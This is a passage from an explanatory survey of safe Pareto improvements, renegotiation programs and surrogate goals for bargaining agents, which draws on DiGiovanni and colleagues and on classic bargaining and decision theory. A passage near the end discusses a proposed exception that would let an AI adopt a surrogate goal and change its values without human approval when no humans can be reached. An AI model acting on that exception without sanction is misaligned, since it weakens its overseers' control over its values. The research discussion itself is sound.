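- **Ben's program has a fallback, but the functions disagree.** Both programs play the default outcome, so again nothing changes.
- **The functions agree.** Ana gets at least as much as she would have got from the default outcome.

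Adding a fallback never makes Ana worse off, whatever probabilities she gives to these cases. This gives Proposition 2, which states that players who choose to renegotiate whenever doing so makes them no worse off will always use some renegotiation program. If Ana is sure that Ben has no compatible fallback, only this tie-breaking rule gives her a reason to add her own.

For example, suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that Ben's program is prudent, a 30% chance that it is "always slot 2" with no fallback, and a 30% chance that it is "always slot 2" with slot 3 as a fallback. Her expected payoff from "always slot 1" is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Adding the same fallback raises it to 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

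This calculation assumes that Ben's prudent program still yields to Ana's. But suppose it yields only if the text of her program is exactly "always slot 1". Adding a fallback changes the text, so his program goes to slot 2. Ana's expected payoff falls to 0.3, and she would do better without the fallback. Ben's program can therefore punish renegotiation even if he didn't intend it to.

Ben might also treat players with fallbacks differently on purpose. DiGiovanni notes that agents may prefer to rely on coarse information, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, because they worry that responding to finer details could let others exploit them. An agent that refuses to use SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who does.

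The proof also keeps Ben's program fixed while Ana changes hers, which makes sense if they submit their programs simultaneously. Suppose instead that Ben reads Ana's program before choosing his own. If she submits "always slot 1" with no fallback, he gets 1 by joining her and 0 otherwise, so he joins her and she gets 3. If she adds slot 3 as a fallback, he can also get 1 by insisting on slot 2 with the same fallback, so he no longer has a reason to yield and she may end up with 1.

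DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choices, but says this needs to be checked more precisely. An agent might announce its commitment first to influence others. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs and reasoning behind it.

One agent's choice may be evidence of another's even when they choose simultaneously. If Ana and Ben use copies of the same AI system, Ana's decision to insist is evidence that Ben will insist too. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, requires that each agent either regards such evidence as negligible or ignores it.

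### Agreeing on a fallback

Proposition 2 shows that each player is willing to use some renegotiation program, but the programs help only if their functions agree. Suppose two countries would both prefer a lottery to a war. If one accepts only a lottery that matches each side's chance of winning the war, while the other insists on equal chances, the SPI selection problem arises again, and they fight because they cannot agree on a lottery.

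DiGiovanni and colleagues make agreement easier by letting each program accept a set of outcomes. They assume players can use joint lotteries, so any weighted average of the payoffs in the Scheduling Game's table is possible. For example, a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 gives expected payoffs of (2, 2).

Their Algorithm 2, conditional set-valued renegotiation, starts like Algorithm 1. If both programs have the right structure, they work out the default outcome. Each then produces a set of acceptable outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the default. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, one that no other outcome there improves on. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

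Suppose that after a clash, Ana will accept any outcome that gives Ben no more than 1. This includes slot 1, her favourite, but also many outcomes that are worse for both. If Ben accepts only outcomes that give Ana no more than 1, the best outcome both accept is (1, 1), which they get by meeting in slot 3. If he accepts anything, the best outcome both accept is slot 1, and she gets 3. By accepting a range of outcomes, Ana avoids a clash with a tough opponent without giving up her best outcome against a generous one.

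The players don't have to bargain over the selection rule, because they can reproduce the result of any rule by changing their sets. If a different rule would have led them to (2, 2), for instance, each can accept only (2, 2), and every rule will then select it. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that neither player has a reason to favour one rule over another. The players still have to use the same rule, just as they have to write their programs in a common language.

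A player's set also has to depend on the other player's program. Suppose Ana initially accepts only outcomes that give Ben no more than 0.8. If Ben's set limits her to 1, they end up at (1, 0.8), and she would lose nothing by adding (1, 1) to her set. But if his set limits her to 2, they would otherwise end up at (2, 0.8), and adding (1, 1) could reduce her payoff from 2 to 1 by allowing the selection rule to choose it. She wants to add (1, 1) only in the first case, so her program has to read his before choosing her set.

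### The guaranteed minimum

The Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, lists the lowest payoff each player gets across all efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Ana's lowest payoff among these is 1, in slot 2, and Ben's is 1, in slot 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as meeting in slot 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how players can reach at least this level without agreeing on a fallback in advance. Ana first works out the outcome her program would have reached against Ben's. She then adds a group of outcomes, called her Pareto meet projection, to her set. Each of these outcomes gives Ben exactly 1 or what he would already have got, whichever is more, and gives Ana at least 1 and no less than she would already have got.

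In the example where Ana's original set limits Ben to 0.8, the projection has the following effect:

| Ben's set | Original result | Outcomes Ana adds | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana gets at most 1** | 1, 0.8 | Ben gets 1 and Ana gets 1 to 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana gets at most 2** | 2, 0.8 | Ben gets 1 and Ana gets 2 to 3 | 2, 1 |

Ben gains in both cases and Ana loses nothing.

Theorem 3 generalises this result. It assumes that adding outcomes to the overlap that are at least as good for both players as the current choice never makes the selection rule's choice worse for either player. It also assumes that Ana is certain that Ben won't punish her for using Algorithm 2 or for adding her projection. More precisely, any change to his set in response to her projection can only add outcomes from that projection.

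Given these assumptions, adding the projection cannot hurt Ana. If Ben's set contains none of the outcomes she adds, the overlap stays the same and so does the result. If it contains some of them, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the original result, so the selection rule's choice cannot become worse for either.

The guarantee follows when both players add their projections. Suppose Ana would originally accept only slot 1 after a clash and Ben would accept only slot 2. Their sets don't overlap, so both get 0. Ana's projection adds outcomes that give Ben 1 and her between 1 and 3, and Ben's adds the same outcomes with the roles swapped. The sets now overlap at (1, 1), so the players meet in slot 3. They didn't have to agree on slot 3 beforehand, and each can still get 3 if the other concedes.

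As in Proposition 2, the argument shows only that Ana does no worse by extending her set. If she is certain that Ben will reject everything she could add, she has no reason to extend it. The guarantee therefore assumes that players accept more outcomes whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, an assumption DiGiovanni and colleagues consider reasonable.

The results extend to more than two players, but DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all players know each other's payoffs. They think programs that disclose private information under certain conditions could make this assumption unnecessary, but they don't prove it.

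The guarantee's value depends on the game. Macé and colleagues imagine two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, or fight a war in which each loses 50. Each country's lowest efficient payoff is 0, so the guarantee protects it from the loss of war but doesn't ensure that it gets any territory. If failing to agree left both sides with nothing, as in the earlier pie-splitting examples, the guarantee would add nothing.

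The guarantee can also be lopsided. In the example where Ben has no use for more than half the pie, every efficient division gives Ana at least half, while Ben's share can be as low as 0, so the PMM is (1/2, 0). If Ana's commitment to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution conflicted with Ben's commitment to the Nash solution, renegotiation would guarantee Ana half the pie and Ben nothing.

In the Demand Game, one efficient outcome is for an armed country to invade an unarmed one, which gives the victim −5. The PMM is therefore (−5, −5). This is worse than war, which gives each country −3, so the guarantee is useless. If we remove the unarmed actions first, the lowest efficient payoff rises to 0, and the guarantee would protect each country from war. The guarantee's value can therefore depend on which actions the analyst includes, even if nobody would take them.

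Rabin's earlier result about players who talk before they act gives a similar guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues explain that it holds if each player knows the other's strategy, apart from any randomness in it, but fails if their beliefs can be wrong. In their model, programs provide the same minimum even when players misjudge each other, because the programs can still settle on a fallback after their demands conflict. According to Macé and colleagues, Yudkowsky proposed a procedure in 2013 that gives the same guarantee to agents with different ideas of fairness. He did not prove that each agent would choose to take part.

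### Why the guarantee goes no higher

Meeting in slot 3 gives Ana and Ben half of what they could expect from a coin toss between slots 1 and 2. Ana could add the coin toss to her set, and Ben would get 2 if he accepted it. But he would then have a reason to exclude slot 1 from his set, in case the selection rule chose it and gave him only 1. Ana could then end up with 2 instead of the 3 she might have had.

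According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, adding Ana's projection doesn't create this temptation, because no outcome in it is better for Ben and worse for Ana than the original result. In the Scheduling Game, slot 3 gives Ben a payoff of 1 after a clash, the same as he would get by conceding slot 1. The PMM is the most the players can offer each other without rewarding anyone for refusing to concede.

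Repeated renegotiation need not take them much further. Suppose the programs renegotiate for ten rounds, each starting from the result of the last, and every round has to make both players better off. Ana expects that by the final round Ben will accept outcomes that give her up to 2.9. To reach 2.9, she needs to let him have only 1.1, and offering him more would gain her nothing. She therefore raises her limit on his payoff by 0.01 a round, from 1.01 in the first round to 1.10 in the last.

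If Ben has the same beliefs about her, he raises his limit on her payoff equally slowly. Their payoffs rise from (1.01, 1.01) in the first round to (1.1, 1.1) in the last, although (2, 2) was available throughout. Each makes only tiny concessions because each expects the other to make large ones.

Proposition 5 shows that this can happen in a wide class of bargaining games. For any fixed number of rounds and any margin above zero, some beliefs satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3 but leave the players within that margin of the PMM. So no higher minimum holds for all such beliefs, although players with more accurate beliefs may do much better.

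### A fallback that invites tougher bargaining

In 2024, Macé and colleagues described the assumptions about players' beliefs as mild. DiGiovanni is more cautious, writing in the agenda that Algorithm 2 needs reworking. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that once a player adds the projection, that player's program offers its fallback to anyone using the same general kind of program, however aggressively the other program renegotiates.

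Suppose Ana's original program would accept only slot 1 after a clash. Ben gets a payoff of 1 if his program accepts slot 1 and 0 if it refuses, so he has a good reason to accept. Once Ana adds her projection, she will also accept slot 3, so a program that refuses slot 1 can still get Ben a payoff of 1. He now loses nothing by using that program, and he does better with it if there is any chance that Ana will accept slot 2. If he switches to it, Ana's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

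Theorem 3 still holds, because it assumes Ana is certain that Ben won't punish her, but that certainty is now harder to justify. The fallback gives Ben exactly as much as he would get by conceding, so he no longer has a reason to concede, as in the first example of renegotiation in the Scheduling Game.

The suggested repair is for Ana's program to offer the fallback only if Ben's program bargains no harder against players who offer one than against those who don't. Suppose his program would accept slot 1 from a player without a fallback but refuses it from Ana because she has one. It would then lose the fallback and get 0, whereas accepting would have given it 1. If Ben understands this, he has no reason to submit such a program, so Ana need not fear it.

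DiGiovanni says the repair appears straightforward, but that the Center on Long-Term Risk still needs to confirm formally that it works. The repair would also make the guarantee depend more on verifiable counterfactuals, because Ana's program would have to establish how Ben's program would have treated her without a fallback.

Even a perfect check of Ben's program would not reveal why he chose it. He might decide to refuse slot 1 from everybody because he expects most opponents to have a fallback. His program would then treat Ana the same as everyone else and pass her test, even though the prospect of renegotiation had raised his demand.

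## When a decision can be analysed in separate parts

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether a player should add a fallback, holding the player's default demand fixed. This is an example of factorisation, which means analysing the parts of a decision separately. Everyone does this because nobody can weigh every choice against every other. Whether it gives the right answer depends on how the parts affect each other, and the conditions under which it does are easiest to see when only one person is choosing.

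### Settling one part first

Suppose Ana is planning a weekend away. She has to pick a destination and either an ordinary or a refundable ticket, which cost the same. The city is worth 6 to her in any weather. The coast is worth 10 in sunshine and 0 in rain, which are equally likely. With a refundable ticket, she can cancel if rain is coming and spend the weekend at home, which is worth 4. With an ordinary ticket, cancelling would cost her so much that she would travel anyway.

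| | City | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary ticket** | 6 | 5 |
| **Refundable ticket** | 6 | 7 |

The refundable ticket is at least as good for both destinations, so Ana can choose it before she decides where to go. More generally, let *U*(*f*, *p*) be the payoff from combining option *f* in one choice with option *p* in another. If *U*(*f*, *p*) ≥ *U*(*g*, *p*) for every *p*, then

max over *p* of *U*(*f*, *p*) ≥ max over *p* of *U*(*g*, *p*).

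The best plan with *f* is at least as good as the best plan with *g*. Suppose we take the best plan with *g* and replace *g* with *f*, keeping the second part the same. This cannot lower the payoff, and the best plan with *f* is at least as good as the resulting plan.

This argument shows which ticket Ana should buy but not where she should go. With an ordinary ticket she would choose the city, and with a refundable one she should choose the coast. If she picked the city assuming she would have an ordinary ticket, and then bought a refundable one, she would get 6 instead of 7.

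The argument also assumes that every destination is available with the better ticket. Suppose the chance of sunshine is only 20%. The coast is then worth 2 with an ordinary ticket and 5.2 with a refundable one, and the city is still worth 6 with either. If the airline sells refundable tickets only to the coast, Ana's best plan with a refundable ticket is worth 5.2, so she should buy an ordinary ticket to the city.

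Analysing the parts separately also requires that the choice not change anyone else's behaviour. Suppose both kinds of ticket are on sale for both places, but the city is worth 6 to Ana only if Ben comes too, and 5 if she goes alone. If Ben hears that she has a refundable ticket, he will expect her to cancel and make other plans. Her best refundable plan is again worth 5.2, so the ordinary ticket is better.

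The inequality still holds in this case. Once Ana includes Ben's reaction in the payoffs, the city is worth 5 with a refundable ticket and 6 with an ordinary one, so the refundable ticket is no longer at least as good everywhere. She would be wrong to compare the tickets as if his plans were fixed. DiGiovanni and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that adding a fallback does not change how the other program responds.

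### Spending a budget in two stages

Ana needed to know her ticket to choose her destination, but not the other way round. Economists have studied a similar problem in two-stage budgeting, where a consumer first divides her income between groups of goods, such as food and travel, and then spends each group's budget without looking at what she is buying in the others. *Separable Utility and Aggregation* (Gorman, 1959) gives the classic result on when this works.

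Ana can carry out the second stage for food if food is weakly separable from everything else, meaning her ranking of food baskets never depends on what else she has. Her overall payoff then has the form *U*(*v*(food), other goods), where *v* measures how good the food is and *U* rises with *v*.

For example, suppose *v* is the square root of loaves × cheeses, a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 4. Ana maximises *v* by spending half her food budget on each. With a budget of 40, she buys 20 loaves and 5 cheeses, which gives *v* = √100 = 10. She can work this out without knowing her travel plans.

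Now suppose she has to choose between cheese and cake, and her drinks come out of a separate budget.

| | Cheese | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| **Wine** | 5 | 3 |
| **Tea** | 2 | 4 |

She can't choose her food without knowing what she will drink, because cheese is better with wine and cake is better with tea. If cheese were also better with tea, worth 4 against 1 for cake, she could buy the cheese without knowing the drink, even though the drink would still affect her payoff.

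Setting the budgets is harder than spending them. In the example with bread and cheese, a food budget of *m* always gives *v* = *m*/4, so Ana can treat food as a single good with a price of 4 when she compares it with travel. This works because she buys bread and cheese in the same proportions whatever her budget, which economists call homothetic preferences. Suppose instead that she buys only bread until she has 20 loaves, and then only cheese. A rise in the price of cheese would not affect what she can buy with a food budget of 15, but it would reduce what she can buy with 50, so no single price could represent the cost of food.

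Gorman's conditions specify when a consumer can set her budgets using only her total income and a price index for each group of goods. Gorman did not work out a procedure for calculating the budgets. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1970) did so in *Homothetic Separability and Consumer Budgeting*, and proved that the procedure is consistent exactly when the consumer's utility is separable into homothetic parts. Gorman had also excluded by assumption the case of two groups, such as food and travel. *Two-stage budgeting* later added this case to his theorem.

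### Choices spread over time

A decision tree maps out choices and chance events in order. Separability is the principle that the right choice at any point in the tree is the one that would be right if the tree began there. An agent who accepts separability can divide a long plan by date and treat each later choice as a fresh problem when it arrives.

Hammond relied on this principle in his 1988 argument that rational agents maximise expected utility. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* summarises his premises, including that only consequences may matter. If two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. Anything else a person cares about, such as regret or past costs, must be included in the description of a consequence.

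The updateless agent described earlier violates separability. It pays the $100 after the coin lands heads, although it would have no reason to pay if that choice were the whole problem.

Ordinary planning can raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each one seems well suited to her concerns. Suppose Ana wants to study tonight but knows that by evening she will prefer to watch television. She could pay 3 for a desk in a library with no television.

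| | Value to Ana in the morning | Value to Ana in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| **Study at home** | 10 | 6 |
| **Study in the library** | 7 | 3 |
| **Watch television at home** | 0 | 8 |

If Ana treats the evening as a fresh problem, she will watch television whenever she is at home. She foresees this in the morning and pays for the desk. McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which she plans to study at home and then does so because that was the plan. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* reports his argument that such a plan can be justified both when she makes it and when she carries it out, because it saves resources that she values at both times. Here it saves the 3 she would have spent on the desk, and at both times she prefers studying at home to studying in the library.

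By evening, however, the desk is no longer an option, and Ana would gain 2 by switching on the television. McClennen would have her compare whole plans. If she were someone who would switch it on, she would have gone to the library and ended up with 3. A supporter of separability would say that this comparison was useful in the morning but gives her no reason to study now. People disagree in the same way about whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that has already failed.

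Someone who values past commitments may reject separability for another reason. Suppose Ana has promised to help Ben move house on Saturday, but when Saturday comes she would rather rest. She would rest if her choice on Saturday were the whole problem, because there would then be no promise, but if she cares about keeping promises, she will help him.

A supporter of separability can reply that resting after breaking a promise is a different consequence from just resting. This saves the principle but makes it less useful, because Ana can no longer analyse her choice on Saturday without knowing what she promised.

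### How much of the problem to include

Savage, who developed the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, described an extreme case in which a person makes a single decision, once and for all, about how to live. Since nobody can do this, people analyse smaller problems, which Savage called small worlds. Like someone who factorises a decision, they have to judge what they can leave out without changing the answer.

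*Making decisions in large worlds* explains Savage's distinction between small and large worlds using two proverbs he quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though many of his followers do.

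Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, emphasises that people construct small worlds rather than simply find them. He sees an expected-utility calculation as an argument by analogy, which compares a real problem with a gambler's problem in a game of pure chance and may or may not be convincing. For example, in her first table of tickets and destinations, Ana treated the weather as a gamble and left Ben out, so no calculation within that table could have shown her that his plans mattered.

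### Threats first, then division

In bargaining, each side's behaviour usually depends on the other's, but Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, found a useful way to divide the problem into parts. He considered two people whose interests partly conflict and who can make an enforceable agreement. An earlier version with the same title (1950) derives the solution in two ways, from general axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

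Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe how this works when the players can pay each other. Each player first declares a threat, which is what they will do if the talks fail. They then agree on the plan with the highest total payoff and share the gain equally. Let *v* be that total, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the payoffs if both carry out their threats. The gain from agreeing is *v* − *d*₁ − *d*₂, so player 1 receives

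*d*₁ + (*v* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*v* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2,

and player 2 receives (*v* − *d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

The total *v* does not depend on the threats, so player 1 wants to maximise *d*₁ − *d*₂ and player 2 wants to minimise it. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a value that each side can guarantee on average. The players can therefore work out their threats and their joint plan separately. They need only the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂ from the analysis of threats, much as Ana needed only one price for food when she set her budgets.

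Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an example with two hot-dog vendors, here called Ana and Ben. Every day, each vendor goes to either the airport, which has 80 customers, or the beach, which has 200. Ana earns $3 per customer and Ben earns $1. If they go to the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Ben: airport | Ben: beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
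| **Ana: beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The best joint plan sends Ana to the beach and Ben to the airport, for a total of 680. The threats depend on Ana's payoff minus Ben's in each cell, which is 80 or 40 if she goes to the airport and 520 or 200 if she goes to the beach. She does better to threaten the beach whatever he does, and his best reply is to threaten the beach too. The difference is then 300 − 100 = 200, so Ana gets (680 + 200)/2 = 440 and Ben gets 240. She earns 600 at the beach and pays him 160 to stay away.

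A threat can matter even if the player would never want to carry it out. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, player 1 can accept an outcome worth (1, 5) or (2, 4), depending on what player 2 chooses, or she can leave both with nothing. Without a deal, she would accept and the result would be (1, 5). Her threat to leave both with nothing changes the difference between their payoffs (player 1's minus player 2's) from −4 to 0, so they split the total of 6 equally. In a variant where player 2 can reduce player 1's payoff from carrying out the threat by 1, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5.

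Studying threats separately can also reveal an advantage that is otherwise hard to see. In an earlier draft, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), Kohlberg and Neyman describe this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The possible payoffs are symmetrical, and each player can guarantee an average of 0. But the row player can finish 1 ahead by choosing the top row, whatever the other player does. They therefore split the total of 3 as (2, 1).

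The draft uses a version of the theory for more than two players to analyse bribery. If a large number of people need one official's approval before they can produce anything, the official's position is worth about a quarter of their total output. If refusing approval for no good reason brings an expected punishment equal to a fraction *c* of the lost output, the official's share is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². When *c* is one half, the share falls to about a sixteenth of total output.

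Nash's division of the problem depends on strong assumptions. Kalai and Kalai note that players must be able to make binding agreements and pay each other, and must care only about their average payoff in money. Without side payments, the main theories of bargaining no longer agree on one answer. In the vendor example without side payments, the Nash solution gives Ana 420 and Ben 140 if they start from the same threats. More generally, the amount one player gains when the other gives up 1 may depend on where they settle. Where they settle depends on their threats, so they can no longer choose threats by looking at *d*₁ − *d*₂ alone.

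The players must also be committed to their threats. In a longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote Harsanyi and Selten's distinction between variable threats, which players choose and can commit to, and fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens without a deal. With fixed threats, only the division remains to be settled. If Ben expects Ana to abandon her threat as soon as the talks fail, it has no effect on the division. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

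### Bargaining one issue at a time

Negotiators often divide a dispute by subject instead. Suppose Ana and Ben have to settle two issues. Getting all of issue 1 is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and getting all of issue 2 is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben. They can divide each issue in any proportion but cannot pay each other.

| | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Halve each issue** | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 |
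| **Ana takes issue 1, Ben takes issue 2** | 3 | 3 |

When two agents bargain over two issues, splitting each issue in half looks efficient if they consider it alone, because any other division would help one agent and hurt the other. They can see that the split is wasteful only when they consider both issues together.

If Ana and Ben could pay each other, they could bargain over each issue separately without this loss. Issue 1 creates the most value, 3, if Ana takes all of it. If neither has a threat that gives an advantage, Nash's formula gives each of them 1.5, so Ana takes the issue and pays Ben 1.5. On issue 2, Ben takes everything and pays Ana 1.5, so each ends up with 3 overall. Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms include this property, that the value of playing two unrelated games is the sum of their separate values.

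Laboratory evidence also supports negotiating over issues together when people have different priorities. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found that participants often traded the efficient set of issues even when they lacked information about individual issues, but that good agreements depended heavily on being able to bundle issues. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain from a deal, although it could encourage people to take risks that ended in conflict.

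Acharya and Ortner (2012) model two parties with opposite priorities, like Ana and Ben, who can settle one issue now but the other only later. They find that the parties may delay agreement on the first issue until they can negotiate the second too. If partial agreements are possible, the parties never leave an issue completely unresolved. They may settle part of the first issue immediately and keep the rest to trade later.

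### A test for any proposed split

Anyone who wants to settle one part of a decision separately can ask these questions:

1. **Are the same options available throughout?** List the options for this part and check that each can be combined with every option for the other parts.
2. **Will anyone else react?** Other people may respond to the choice itself or to a prediction of it. Include their reactions in the payoffs before comparing options. This may be the hardest step for a bargainer who wants to set its demand separately from its response to conflict.
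3. **Does the same option always do best?** Fix the other parts in one way, find the best option for this part, and then try every other way of fixing them. If one option is always at least as good as the rest, it is safe to choose it now.
4. **Could the parties trade across the parts?** If several people have to agree, check whether a concession in one part could buy a larger gain in another.

If a split fails the test, a different one may pass. Ana has to choose her food and drink together, but she may still be able to plan her travel later.

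## Whether demands can be separated from the handling of conflict

A bargainer who sets a demand first and plans for conflict later splits one decision into two. Let *p* be the base program, which sets the demand, and let *f* be a transformation that changes only what happens after a clash. In a renegotiation program, for example, *p* is the default and *f* adds the fallback. If *f* is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), its guarantee compares outcomes with and without *f* for the same *p*, but a bargainer who knows about *f* may choose a different *p*.

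### How a harmless clash raises the best demand

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100. Ana can demand 50, which Ben always accepts, or 80, which he accepts with probability 0.7. If he refuses, they fight, and each loses 100. They could instead agree to simulate the fight and honour the result, which is one of DiGiovanni's main examples of an SPI. For simplicity, suppose the simulated fight is a draw that leaves both with 0.

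| | Real fight | Simulated fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana demands 50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **Ana demands 80** | 26, −16 | 56, 14 |

If Ana demands 50, replacing real fights with simulated ones makes no difference because she and Ben never fight. If she demands 80, it raises both expected payoffs by 30. Neither party is worse off at either demand, so the change is an SPI. But it also raises Ana's best demand from 50 to 80. Once she adjusts, her expected payoff rises from 50 to 56 and Ben's falls from 50 to 14.

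As with Ana's choice of ticket, an option that is at least as good for her in every case cannot make her best plan worse. But Ben doesn't choose Ana's demand. With her demand fixed at 50, simulating the fight leaves him no worse off, but he loses 36 when she then raises it to 80. An SPI limits only the effect of simulating the fight, not the effect of her higher demand.

DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, since an SPI can lead a bargainer to demand more by making conflict less harmful, much as insurance can make people careless. In this example, if each party loses *c* in a fight, demanding 80 gives Ana 56 − 0.3*c*, so she prefers it to 50 only when *c* is below 20. If simulated fights also made Ben bolder, so that he accepted a demand of 80 less than 62.5% of the time, Ana would go back to demanding 50.

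Ben does better here by refusing to simulate fights, and his refusal wastes nothing because no real fights would have happened. Refusing would be more wasteful if some fights happened anyway, for example if he accepted a demand of 50 only 90% of the time.

| | Real fight | Simulated fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana demands 50** | 35, 35 | 45, 45 |
| **Ana demands 80** | 26, −16 | 56, 14 |

If Ana kept demanding 50, the simulation would be worth 10 to each of them. But Ben expects her to switch to 80, which would leave him with 14, so he refuses and both stay at 35. Ana would gain 10 if she could convince him that she would keep demanding 50.

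### Better than the default but not every alternative

Oesterheld identified a related problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In the framework of Oesterheld and Conitzer, the principals' default is to tell their delegates to play the original game as well as they can. An SPI is certain to do at least as well as that default, but it may not be better than the many other instructions the principals could give.

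In the Demand Game, suppose Aliceland expects its default instruction to give a 10% chance of war, a 20% chance that Aliceland wins the desert, a 60% chance that Bobbesia wins it, and a 10% chance that both yield. Its expected payoff is 0.2. With the SPI, the commissions clash without armies instead of going to war, which raises its expected payoff to 0.6.

Aliceland could also order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission can see this order and yields 80% of the time, Aliceland's expected payoff is 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1. This is higher than its expected payoff under the SPI, although the SPI was certain to be at least as good as the default. Bobbesia may reason the same way, and if both countries give the order, they go to war.

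DiGiovanni makes the general point that an SPI guarantees that everyone likes the changed game's outcome, Π(*G*′), at least as much as the original's, Π(*G*), but someone may still prefer Π(*G*\*), the outcome of some other game *G*\* that the principals could have given their delegates.

One way to close the gap is to find an *f* that improves on every possible base program, so that no default has a special status. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this with renegotiation programs. Aliceland could then add a fallback to its aggressive order. If Bobbesia accepted the fallback and its commission still yielded 80% of the time, Aliceland would expect a payoff of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8.

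However, the fallback also removes the commission's reason to yield, as it removed Ben's in the Scheduling Game. An *f* that improves on every base program answers the objection that a different instruction would have been better without *f*. But it leaves open which base program to use and whether the other side will keep responding to that program in the same way.

### Why the order of decisions matters

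Oesterheld also discusses decision factorisation as a solution. The principal decides separately whether to adopt the SPI, comparing it only with the default, and leaves its other commitments for later. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that it is important to "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide whether to make other commitments".

The second version of the 50-or-80 example shows why. Suppose Ana gives her AI system a surrogate goal that makes it count a simulated fight as a loss of 100, and then lets it choose the demand. The system expects 35 from demanding 50 and 26 from demanding 80, so it demands 50. Because the simulated fights do no real harm, Ana and Ben each get 45.

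Now suppose Ana fixes the demand before she adopts the surrogate goal. She knows that a simulated fight will not reduce her payoff, so she compares 45 with 56 and demands 80. Ben gets 14. DiGiovanni explains that the same surrogate goal leads to a different demand because an agent cares about threats against that goal only once it has adopted it.

However, Ana can compare the two orders before doing anything. If Ben would join in either case, she prefers to fix the demand first and get 56. She has a reason to adopt the surrogate goal first only if Ben can tell which order she followed and would refuse to simulate fights if she fixed the demand first. She would then get 45 instead of 35. The case for splitting the decision this way therefore depends on whether Ben can observe the order.

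Timing could also matter in AI development, because if surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before any other bargaining commitment, developers who wait may lose the option. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who guard against misalignment by forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. But commitment races also push agents to make other commitments early, so adopting a surrogate goal may have to compete with demands that seem just as urgent.

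### Conditions on the demand itself

DiGiovanni defines a full strategy as an SPI combined with the base programs it is applied to, and proposes three conditions that a full strategy might satisfy. Here *d*(*q*) is the demand that a program *q* makes, and *f*(*p*)ᵢ is party *i*'s program after the SPI has changed it.

- **Demand preservation:** For each party, *d*(*f*(*p*)ᵢ) = *d*(*p*ᵢ). The changed program makes the same demand as the base program.
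- **Participation independence:** The strategy preserves demands, and each party's base program is the one it would have chosen *if the others had used* their base programs without the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** The strategy preserves demands, and each party's base program is the one it would have chosen *if it had believed that the others would use* their base programs without the SPI.

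Demand preservation alone is a weak condition. Algorithm 1 satisfies it because a renegotiation program starts from the same default whichever opponent it faces. But a program that demands 80 and then simulates any fight also satisfies it, if its base program demands 80 too. The condition compares the two programs, regardless of why Ana chose a base program that demands 80.

The other two conditions concern that choice, and an agent can satisfy one while violating the other. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would not join. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

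For example, suppose Ana must choose her demand before she learns whether Ben will simulate fights. He always accepts a demand of 50, and he accepts 60 with probability 0.9 whether or not he joins. Each of them again loses 100 in a real fight, and both end up with 0 after a simulated one.

| | Ben joins | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana demands 50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **Ana demands 60** | 54, 36 | 44, 26 |

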